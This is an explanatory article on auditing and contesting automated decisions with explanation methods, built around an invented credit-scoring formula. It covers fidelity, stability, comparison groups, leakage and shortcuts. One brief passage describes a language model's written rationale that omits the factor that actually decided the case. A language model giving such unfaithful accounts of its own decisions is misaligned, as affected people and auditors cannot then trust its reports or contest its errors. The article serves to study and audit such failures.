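# Using explanations to audit automated decisions and to contest them

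## Explanations of single decisions and their two uses

When a lender's model refuses a loan, the lender or an outside auditor can produce an explanation of why the model gave that output for that applicant. The same is possible for models that screen job applications, flag insurance claims or pick out students suspected of cheating. Auditors, who may work for the lender, for a regulator or independently, read many such explanations to learn whether the model relies on sensible inputs, makes avoidable errors or discriminates. The refused applicant has one explanation and wants to know whether that refusal was right.

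Knowing how well a model works overall does not settle whether it decided a particular case correctly, or the reverse. A model that judges 95 borrowers in 100 correctly still misjudges five, and a poor model will sometimes be right to refuse a loan. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made nearly the same distinction in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, one of the two best-known explanation methods. They separated trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. For the second kind of trust, they proposed showing people explanations of cases chosen to represent the model's behaviour without repetition, which is already a small audit.

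### A refused loan

A small invented credit model will serve as the example throughout. It has four inputs and computes a score:

score = 0.02 × income in thousands − 0.03 × debt ratio in per cent + 0.10 × years of credit history − 0.40 if the applicant lives in district D

The debt ratio is the share of income that goes to debt payments. The lender approves any application that scores 0 or above. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 35 and three years of credit history, and lives in D. The score is 0.80 − 1.05 + 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.35, so the lender refuses the application.

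A formula this short can be understood without a special method. The methods below exist for models that no one can read directly, such as a combination of several hundred decision trees. The short formula is useful here because a reader can check by hand what each kind of explanation gets right and leaves out.

### Kinds of explanation

A **reason code** is a standard reason for a refusal, picked from a fixed list, such as "debt-to-income ratio". Reason codes spread because of US credit law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in 1974 and widened in 1976, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require a lender that turns someone down to send a notice. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* lists transparency in lending decisions as one purpose of the notices under the first act. The notices can be terse. The official commentary on the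 rules, *Comment for 1002.9* from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), says that a lender must disclose the principal reasons, but that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

The commentary also describes a way to choose the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, and reports the factors with the largest shortfall. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 30 and 5.5 years of credit history, and one applicant in four lives in D. This gives the following comparison.

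| Input | Applicant's points | Average points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| District D | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Credit history | +0.30 | +0.55 | −0.25 |
| Income | +0.80 | +1.00 | −0.20 |
| Debt ratio | −1.05 | −0.90 | −0.15 |
| Total | −0.35 | +0.55 | −0.90 |

Under this method, the notice would list the applicant's place of residence as the first reason and the debt ratio as the last. The CFPB also allows a comparison with applicants who only just passed, which can change the order. If applicants at the pass mark averaged an income of 42, a debt ratio of 33 and 3.5 years of history, and half of them lived in D, the debt ratio would move from fourth place to second, even though the model and the applicant had not changed.

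**Feature attributions.** The last column of the table is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method that produces these numbers for any model. SHAP starts from the model's average output, adds the applicant's actual values one at a time, and records how far each one moves the expected output. In a complicated model, the order in which the values are added can change the results, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide the proceeds of joint work.

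The numbers add up to the actual output minus the average output, here −0.90. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit has this property and two others: a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes to give that input a larger contribution. For a weighted sum like the loan formula, if the inputs are independent of one another, each input's number is weight × (applicant's value − average value). For income that is 0.02 × (40 − 50) = −0.20, as in the table.

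LIME explains a decision by imitating the model near that one case. It generates several thousand variations of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simpler model with only a few inputs to the results, giving the most weight to the variations closest to the original. The simpler model's weights are the explanation. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a doctor sees that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards a prediction of flu and that "no fatigue" counted against it. An ordinary linear fit to the loan formula would reproduce the formula's weights. If the model is nonlinear, the linear fit is accurate only near the case. How closely it matches the model there is called its fidelity, which has to be measured.

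A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the idea its present form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their example is a person who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had taken other values while everything else stayed the same.

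In the loan example, any one of four changes would have reversed the refusal:

- an income of 57.5 instead of 40
- a debt ratio of about 23.3 per cent instead of 35
- 6.5 years of credit history instead of 3
- an address outside D, which lifts the score to 0.05

All four statements are true, and so are many others that combine changes, such as an income of 45 with a debt ratio of 30 and four years of history, which scores exactly 0. Programs that generate counterfactuals usually search for the smallest change, but pounds, percentage points and years have no common unit, so which change is smallest depends on the measure chosen. As a proportion of the applicant's present figures, the debt ratio needs the smallest change of the three numerical inputs. It would have to fall by a third, while income would have to rise by 44 per cent and credit history would have to more than double. Yet the debt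 ratio has the smallest attribution. An applicant who received only the attributions and one who received only the nearest counterfactual could therefore form quite different ideas of what went wrong, although both explanations are correct.

Wachter and colleagues had practical reasons for the proposal. Early expert systems ran on written rules, so an explanation could repeat the rule, for example that a tax cut is appropriate because inflation and trade deficits are high. A modern model may contain millions of interlocking variables, which are nearly impossible to convey to a layperson, and companies want to keep the details secret. A counterfactual can be given without revealing those details and understood without expertise. Wachter and colleagues took the theory behind it from the philosophy of knowledge. If someone would not believe p were q false, then q explains the belief, even when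 the belief is silly. Their example is a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. The birth sign explains the trust but is no evidence of trustworthiness. In the same way, the fourth change on the list establishes that the lender's decision depended on the address, but not whether people in D repay their loans less often.

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) reversed the counterfactual question by looking for facts about a case that are enough to keep the decision the same, whatever happens to the rest. An anchor is an if-then rule that fits the case and nearly always goes with the same output, which they defined as at least 95 per cent of sampled cases. Among the rules that qualified, they preferred the one with the widest coverage, meaning the one that applied to the most cases. For a model trained on data from the Lending Club website, one anchor was a credit score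 of 649 or below, which was enough by itself for the prediction "bad loan".

For the refused applicant, a candidate rule might be "lives in D, income at most 40, debt ratio at least 35". The lender refuses everyone who fits this rule and has less than 6.5 years of credit history. Among those with a longer history, it approves some and refuses others, whose incomes are lower or debts heavier than this applicant's. The rule is an anchor only if approved cases make up no more than 5 per cent of the sampled applicants who fit it, which depends on the mix of people in the sample. Adding "history at most 3 years" makes the rule hold without exception, but it then covers fewer people. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that, for decision trees of unlimited depth, an anchor with less than perfect precision does not rule out any possible behaviour of the model, whereas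 a perfect anchor marks off a region in which the decision is certain.

**Written rationales.** Some organisations now have a language model assess the file. Along with its decision, the model can produce a written rationale, which gives reasons in ordinary language and includes any visible step-by-step reasoning. For the applicant in the example, it might write that the credit history is short and the debts are high for the income. Both remarks are accurate. But if the address made the difference to the decision, the rationale is not faithful, because a faithful rationale includes the factors that affected the decision. A written rationale is more output from the model, whereas the other kinds of explanation come from a calculation on the model or its scores.

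These explanations reach different people, and the affected person, the one about whom the organisation decides, seldom gets to choose among them.

| Kind | Who usually produces it | Who usually reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason code | The lender, from its scoring system | The refused applicant; regulators |
| Feature attribution | The organisation's analysts, or an auditor who can run the model | Developers and auditors |
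| Counterfactual explanation | The organisation, with a search program | The affected person |
| Anchor | Anyone who can run the model many times | Developers and auditors |
| Written rationale | The language model that assesses the case | Case handlers and auditors; sometimes the affected person |

### Justification, recourse and contestation

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help the affected person understand the decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change to get a better result in future. Later writers have separated the last two aims. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) sort the purposes of explanation into justification, recourse and contestability.

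Justification concerns the model as a whole and everyone it may be used on. It requires showing that the model is reliable and that using it for this purpose is fair and legitimate. The evidence on reliability is the model's track record, and gathering it takes statistical training, so the burden of proof falls on the developers and on the decision-maker, the organisation that uses the model and answers for its decisions. Recourse is advice on what a person can change to get a better decision next time. Contestation is a challenge to a past decision as wrong or improper, and Huang and Grote point out that the affected person then has to find the error.

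Recourse and contestation start from opposite assumptions, which Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) illustrate with a refused loan in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that they would probably not have repaid the loan, and wants to change both that fact and the decision. An applicant who contests the refusal maintains that they would have repaid, and wants the decision corrected. Huang and Grote call recourse cooperative because the applicant takes the advice on trust, and contestation adversarial because the decision-maker may have reasons to hide a mistake that could lose it money or damage its reputation.

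Three of the four counterfactuals in the loan example, those about income, debt and credit history, are usable recourse advice because the applicant can work on these things or wait for them to change, although 3.5 years is a long wait. They give little ground for complaint, since a lender may properly consider all three. The fourth, a different address, is poor advice because it would mean moving house to get a loan, but the applicant could object to a refusal based on a postcode. Freiesleben and colleagues use a refusal based on a neighbourhood's default rate as an example of a decision that people might contest. Huang and Grote conclude that one counterfactual cannot be expected to serve both purposes, because the features that matter for a challenge, such as race, sex or age, tend to be ones that nobody can easily change.

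This gives the decision-maker some discretion over what to disclose. A lender that sends out only the "smallest" change could truthfully tell the applicant to bring the debt ratio down to 23.3 per cent, without revealing that a different address would have been enough. Huang and Grote therefore argue that people should be free to rely on any counterfactual that would have reversed the decision, not just the smallest, provided that it varies a feature the decision-maker should not have used and that the decision's dependence on that feature is robust. That seems right, but it helps only those who find out that such a counterfactual exists. Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and require only the first for a decision to count as contestable. The address counterfactual could plausibly trigger a review,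 but to overturn the decision the applicant would still have to establish that the lender was wrong to use the district at all.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Whether the lender was wrong to use it depends largely on discrimination law, which starts from protected attributes, the characteristics, such as race or sex, that the law forbids basing decisions on. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. The CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules* includes the example of a lender that requires more paperwork from a minority applicant than from a comparable non-minority applicant. Such treatment is illegal even if no one consciously intended to discriminate.

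The loan formula contains no protected attribute, but it does contain the district. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, an address is a proxy, meaning a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. Suppose half the applicants from one ethnic group live in D, compared with a tenth of all other applicants. The district term then lowers the first group's scores by 0.20 points on average and everyone else's by 0.04. If this leads to markedly more refusals for that group, the result is disparate impact, which is a markedly worse outcome for one group under a rule that does not refer to the group. If the lender picked out D because of who lives there, it is disparate treatment.

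Under US law, a policy with a legitimate rationale can survive a disparate-impact claim even if it leads to worse outcomes for one group. The Supreme Court first accepted such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employment case, and later accepted them in housing, but it has never ruled on credit. For decades, federal lending rules assumed that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covered disparate impact, based on what congressional committees had written about the act. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April and effective 90 days later, reversed that reading on the ground that the act's text does not mention effects. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over the change in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending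 Protections* (2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them together with the Legal Defense Fund. Under the new rule, the applicant from district D could still complain to a federal regulator of disparate treatment, but would need evidence that ethnicity was the reason for the district term, which none of the explanations above provides.

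## Checking that an explanation matches the model

When nobody can read a model, an auditor has to test an explanation against the model's outputs before using it as evidence. The explanation may describe the model inaccurately, change when the auditor reruns the program that generated it, or rest on a comparison that nobody recorded.

### Fidelity, overall and by group

An auditor can check many cases to measure fidelity, which is how closely an explanation's simplified account matches the model. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs near each case, so the auditor can count how often the formula and the model give the same decision. If they give scores instead, the auditor can average the differences between them. At a fidelity of 85 per cent, the formula gives a different decision from the model in 15 cases out of 100, so the explanations in those cases account for decisions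 the model did not make.

A fit score for a single explanation is also an average, taken over the random variations of the case that LIME generates. In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), most of these variations were some distance from the case, and the simple formula matched the model better there than it did nearby. The average therefore overstated the fit near the case, where it mattered. The paper recommends checking the fit at the case itself as well. For a refused applicant, this is a quick check of whether the simple formula also gives a refusal when the applicant's details are entered into it.

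Averages over people can mislead in the same way. Suppose an auditor tests a simplified model on 1,200 cases from two groups.

| Group | Cases | Decisions that match | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 1,000 | 930 | 93% |
| Smaller group | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| Everyone | 1,200 | 1,100 | 91.7% |

The overall figure is close to the larger group's because five-sixths of the cases come from that group. People in the smaller group get a wrong explanation more than twice as often, 15 times in 100 compared with 7. With 200 cases, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A result of 17 matches in 20 would also give 85 per cent but would prove very little, so an auditor should report the counts along with the percentages.

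Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, showed that such gaps occur with real data. They trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a neural network on records from each of four settings. They explained the models with LIME, SHAP and two methods that imitate a whole model, one using a small decision tree and the other using a sum of curves, with one curve per input. For LIME, the average difference in fidelity between groups, in percentage points, was as follows.

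| What the model predicted | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Women and men | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | Five racial groups | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Women and men | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Defendant reoffends | Two racial groups | 0.3 | 2.4 |

For the neural network on the law school data, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the overall average. With the two whole-model methods, fidelity for the worst-served group was up to 13.5 points below average. The worst-served group was not always the smallest in the data.

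SHAP showed no gap when it used every input, because its numbers add up to the model's output by construction. Gaps appeared once the researchers limited SHAP to fewer inputs. A correct total does not show that SHAP attributed the output to the right inputs. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared SHAP's ranking of inputs with how sensitive the model was to each one. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the match was 0.63 for house prices and only 0.29 for wine quality, where the eleven chemical measurements are correlated with one another.

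The direction of the mismatches also matters. Suppose all 30 mismatches in the smaller group are refusals that the simplified model shows as approvals, while the 70 in the larger group are split evenly between the two directions. The simplified model then overstates the smaller group's approval rate by 15 points but matches the larger group's, so an auditor who used it to compare the groups would misjudge the gap by 15 points. Balagopalan and colleagues proved the general rule that the error in the gap equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, with errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

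Later work has confirmed the gaps and traced the largest ones to inputs that relate to the outcome differently in each group. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated 20,000 people and varied one condition at a time. In a neural network that did not receive group membership, LIME's gap was 0.19 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5 per cent of the training data or half. When an input related to the outcome differently in each group, as it would if longer working hours raised men's pay more than women's, the worst gap was 27.6 points, compared with 4.5 from unrepresentative training data and 1.6 from a missing input. When the relation differed in this way, models that received group membership had smaller gaps than models that did not. A lender that removes a protected attribute may therefore make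 its explanations less accurate for one group, and collecting more records may not fix the problem.

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, applied six attribution methods to five small language models, mostly using pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words. They scored each explanation on how well it matched the model, how stable it was and how simple it was. Scores for male and female inputs differed significantly in 72.4 per cent of 5,040 combinations, and in 54.8 per cent they differed by at least 0.2 standard deviations, the usual threshold for a small effect. These differences were most common when the task was to identify gender itself and less common when it was to predict reoffending, so the overall figures probably overstate what a lender would find.

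A fidelity gap is a fault in the explanations, but explanations can also differ between groups because the model treats the groups differently. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, but debt has more weight in one explanation and income has more weight in the other. If fidelity is high for both groups, the difference is evidence about the model. If fidelity is low for one group, the difference may come from the explanation method.

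### Stability

LIME and many versions of SHAP estimate their numbers from random samples, so a second run on the same case can give different results. To test for this, an auditor can run the program perhaps 20 times with different random seeds and compare the results. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) makes this comparison with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions.

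Cosine similarity can miss changes that matter to an applicant. Suppose one run gives the district −0.30, credit history −0.25, income −0.20 and the debt ratio −0.15, and another gives −0.22, −0.27, −0.25 and −0.16. The cosine similarity is high, at 0.98, but the district has dropped from first to third and would disappear from a notice with two reasons. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports the same problem in a credit model that was highly confident in a refusal. Repeated runs put different inputs at the top, but measures based on the size of the numbers could still suggest stability. It is safer to count how often each input appears among the reasons the applicant will receive.

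The remedy for this kind of instability is to take more samples or avoid sampling. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that one version of SHAP calculates exact values for combinations of decision trees, a common type of credit model.

Even exactly calculated explanations can change when the lender replaces the model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared several models trained on credit card defaults in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest inputs kept similar ranks across models, but the ranks of those in the middle varied more. The third and fourth reasons on a refusal notice may well come from that middle group, so they deserve less confidence than the first.

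An auditor can also change the case slightly and see whether the explanation changes by a similar amount. In the loan formula, raising income from 40 to 41 changes one attribution by 0.02 and leaves the rest the same. If the leading reason changes but the model's score barely moves, that is a bad sign. If the score jumps, the new reason could be correct, since models built from decision trees have thresholds where a small change makes a real difference. Checking fidelity does not replace this test. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), grouping numerical inputs into bands changed LIME's attributions while its fit score stayed almost constant.

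### The comparison group

When the refused applicant in the loan example is compared with the average of all applicants, living in district D lowers their score the most. The lender could also compare them with the average approved applicant, who has an income of 60, a debt ratio of 25 and 6.8 years of credit history. One in ten approved applicants lives in D. The average approved applicant scores 1.09 and the refused applicant scores −0.35, so the attributions have to add up to −1.44. The last column below compares the refused applicant with the applicants who only just passed, half of whom live in D.

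| Input | Against all applicants | Against approved applicants | Against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| District D | −0.30 | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Credit history | −0.25 | −0.38 | −0.05 |
| Income | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| Debt ratio | −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| Total | −0.90 | −1.44 | −0.35 |

If the lender compared the applicant with all applicants, a notice with two reasons would list the district and credit history. If it compared the applicant only with approved applicants, the notice would list income and credit history. It would leave out the district even though the model still takes 0.40 points off for it and every figure in the table is correct.

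The difference arises because the lender subtracts the average for approved applicants rather than the average for all applicants. The average approved applicant earns 10 more than the average applicant, which adds 0.20 to the income shortfall. One in ten approved applicants lives in D, compared with one in four of all applicants, which adds only 0.06 to the district's shortfall. The district's number could never go below −0.40, even if no approved applicant lived there, whereas the income shortfall keeps growing as the comparison group's average income rises.

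*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that a comparison with a group is the average of the comparisons with its members. Comparing someone with a person who lives one-tenth in D may seem odd, but it is equivalent to averaging the comparisons with each approved applicant. Nine of every ten approved applicants live outside D, and comparisons with them give −0.40. The tenth lives in D, and that comparison gives 0, so the average is −0.36.

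*Do not explain without context* (2021) used real credit data to explain one applicant's score against three comparison groups. Monthly income was the leading factor when the applicant was compared with all customers or with those who had repaid, but late payments and the use of existing credit mattered more in comparison with customers who had defaulted. Changing the comparison data can also reverse the signs of the attributions. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses a model that adds up its inputs, which are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against a background of zeros, the attributions are also 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against random values between 0 and 10, which average about 5, they are near −4, −3, −2 and −1, so the input that had contributed most now has the smallest effect.

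*RelShap* (2026) reports that the choice of reference data makes a negligible difference, but it compared the training data with the full dataset, and the two had similar distributions. Approved applicants, by contrast, differ from applicants in general because the model selected them.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the comparison to fit the question. For someone who asks why they were refused and not approved, the best match in the table is the group that just passed. The district accounts for more than half of the shortfall against that group, compared with a quarter against approved applicants. A counterfactual is a useful cross-check because an address outside D would have reversed the refusal whichever column the lender used.

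In practice, the applicant does not choose the comparison group. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) observes that lending has no clear criterion for the right reference data and that the system's creator decides, and can therefore deliberately pick a flattering comparison. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which compares refused applicants with ones who passed, notes that figures can add up exactly without showing that the reference was appropriate. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the comparison group is a failure only if the analyst does not state the group or presents the result as the only one possible. This is mathematically right, but knowing that the lender used approved applicants will not help someone who cannot see the columns for other comparison groups.

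### Disagreement between methods

Many analysts run more than one explanation method and hope the results agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the numbers themselves were not comparable across methods.

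Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four count how many of the top few inputs two explanations share, and three of those also require the shared inputs to have the same position, the same sign or both. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of inputs, one by rank correlation and the other pair by pair. The loan attributions against all applicants and against approved applicants share one of their top two inputs. They put three of the six pairs of inputs in the same order, and their rank correlation is 0.2. By these measures the two explanations disagree badly, even though both are correct.

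The researchers then applied six methods to models of tables, text and images. One model was a neural network trained to reproduce the risk ratings of COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict reoffending. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 inputs than on the COMPAS data, which had seven, and more still on news text. But LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on images that the researchers had divided into regions.

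When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, about a third of the reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better matched intuition. Intuition is a poor way to choose between explanations in an audit, because the one that looks wrong may be the one that reveals a fault. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts at work, only two suggested measuring something, such as fidelity.

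Some disagreement disappears on inspection because the methods answer different questions. A linear fit to the loan formula ranks the debt ratio above income, since one percentage point of debt costs 0.03 and one thousand of income earns 0.02. SHAP ranks income above the debt ratio because this applicant is further from the average on income. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found that an important input can become irrelevant under another baseline, the point of comparison that many methods use. Sarpong and Commey therefore suggest checking three things before reporting a conflict:

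- Both methods explain the same output and divide the inputs in the same way.
- They use the same comparison group and treat missing inputs alike. SHAP can fill in a missing income from anyone in the group or only from people with similar debts, and the two agree only if the inputs are independent.
- Neither result is a sampling error that a longer run would remove.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more. This makes analysts' work easier, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so an auditor would still have to measure fidelity.

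### Models that need no separate explanation

A lender could avoid much of this by using a model that people can read. Balagopalan and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin for the main argument, which is that an explanation must be wrong about some cases if it does not match the model perfectly. With a readable model, the formula is the explanation, so there is no need to check its fidelity.

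Krishna and colleagues' test results for tables of data give little support to the usual defence of complex models, which is that they are more accurate. The researchers make this point about deep neural networks, but on COMPAS, logistic regression and the neural network both scored 84 per cent. On German credit records, logistic regression scored 74 per cent, the neural network 70, boosted trees 69 and a random forest, another combination of decision trees, 75. The credit test had only 200 cases, too few to rank the models reliably, but the figures show no clear gain from complexity. That defence is stronger for images and free text, where nobody has a short formula that works well.

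Readable models also have limits. A weighted sum with several hundred inputs is hard to follow, and Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly readable models left people less able to spot mistakes. A readable model also doesn't settle which comparison group to use. The loan formula fits on one line and still produced three different orders of reasons. For decisions based on tables of figures, though, it seems reasonable to expect a lender to train a simple model too and show what the complex one adds.

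### What to record

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for published attributions and fill it in for an imaginary credit model in a few lines, including a warning that income and the debt ratio are correlated. An auditor's file on a single decision could be about as short:

- the model version, the applicant's inputs, and whether the explanation concerns the score, the probability or the decision
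- the method, its settings, the number of samples and the random seed
- the comparison group, who chose it and why, and the leading reasons under at least one other group
- which inputs are strongly correlated, and how the method filled in missing ones
- fidelity at the case itself and for each protected group, with counts
- how often each reported reason survived repeated runs and small changes to the case
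- the result from a second method, and whether it answered the same question
- the accuracy of the best simple model on the same test cases

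## Using explanations to find a model's errors

An auditor who has confirmed that the explanations match the model can use them to look for faults in the model itself. An explanation can suggest a fault, but only a test can establish one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of past decisions that turned out wrong, including those where the model was most confident. Add borderline cases and some correct decisions for comparison.
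2. Explain every decision in the sample with the same method and settings.
3. Group the cases that have similar explanations.
4. Write down what fault could have produced each group.
5. Change the suspected input and rerun the model, or measure accuracy on all the cases that the fault would affect.

Suppose the lender's software enters 99 years of credit history whenever a credit file fails to arrive. Each year adds 0.10 points in the loan formula, so these applicants get 9.9 points and almost always pass. The auditor generates explanations for 100 approved loans that ended in default. In 12 of them, credit history has an attribution of +9.35 relative to the average real history of 5.5 years, far more than any other input. Only 3 of 100 repaid loans show the same pattern. The auditor looks up the real histories of the 12 borrowers, reruns the model, and finds that it would have refused 8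 of them. Across all approved loans, 18 per cent of those recorded with 99 years of credit history defaulted, compared with 5 per cent of the rest.

This audit cannot find good borrowers whom the model refused, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. To estimate those errors, the lender would have to approve a few randomly chosen applicants below the pass mark, or find out whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders.

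Steps 3 and 4 depend on judgement. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), people looked at groups of images that software had flagged as likely weaknesses of a model. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a group, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that matched it. Different people also formed different hypotheses from the same group.

Some hypotheses fail the test in step 5. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied language models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared, but this does not show that a model relies on the word. They edited such patterns out of the sentences while preserving the meaning, and measured whether the model's prediction changed. One model relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested, and another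 trained on the same data relied on six. In a separate task, classifying reviews as positive or negative, the models relied on none of the suspected patterns.

After repairing a model, the developer has to measure its accuracy again. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) also uses the repaired model's test performance to measure how useful an explanation was for debugging.

### Wrong data and leaked outcomes

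A large error in one person's file is easy to see in any explanation that states the values. If a clerk types a debt ratio of 350 per cent instead of 35, the attribution is −9.6, and a counterfactual would give a reduction from 350 to 23.3. A reason code would show only "debt ratio", which wouldn't reveal the error. A smaller error can do as much damage and be harder to notice. If the true ratio is 23 and the file records 35, the error turns an approval into a refusal, but the explanation looks normal to everyone except the applicant, who knows the real figure.

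Leakage occurs when training data contain information about the outcome that nobody would have when making the decision. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict deaths in hospital from diagnosis codes that staff finalise only after the patient has left. The best model had an AUC of 0.976. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The leak was visible in the model's weights, where cardiac arrest and brain death ranked near the top. Less obviously, a superficial eye injury ranked 17th in another model, possibly because staff record minor complaints only for patients who are doing well. Of 92 published studies that predicted an outcome within the same hospital stay, 37 used these codes, although the databases' documentation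 warns against it.

A model with leaked data makes few errors in testing, so a sample of wrong decisions will not expose the leak. The auditor should also look at confident, correct decisions and be suspicious of very high scores. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) reports perfect scores in predicting which engineering students would drop out. A search of the inputs then found two fields that recorded whether a student was still enrolled and whether the student had graduated.

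Attributions over many cases can help reveal leakage because a leaked input tends to dominate them. In *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease*, SHAP gave unusually high importance to an examination field with phrases such as "wheeze present", and the researchers removed the field. They also warned that SHAP cannot rule out other leaks.

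Some leaks are hard to spot in an explanation because the leaked input is medically plausible. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using a US health survey with 442,067 respondents. Every model had an AUC of about 0.89. Two of the 39 inputs were a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, both of which can result from the heart attack itself. Without them, every model's AUC fell to about 0.84. A doctor who read the explanations would probably have accepted angina as a sensible reason, so to find this leak, someone has to ask when each piece of information entered the record.

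### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that is correlated with the outcome in the training data but has no real connection with it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2 per cent showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2 per cent did. A model trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking the patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data.

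The researchers also trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and drew heatmaps, which are feature attributions laid over an image. The heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the picture. The token was a good clue, but because the heatmaps came from a different network, they could not show that the pneumonia model used the hospital in its predictions. The researchers found evidence for that by retraining the pneumonia model on sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

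| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays in that dataset showed pneumonia, but the gap in the second row is too large to be due to chance.

COVID-19 models had the same problem. The models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. A more direct test is to remove the part of the image that should matter. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes an experiment in which Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays, and some COVID-19 models performed as well as before.

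### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Zech and colleagues already had reason to worry about differences between hospitals. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who was not looking for it. They planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class of training images, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty. To check whether a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the class with the shortcut, and as clean if fewer than 10 per cent did.

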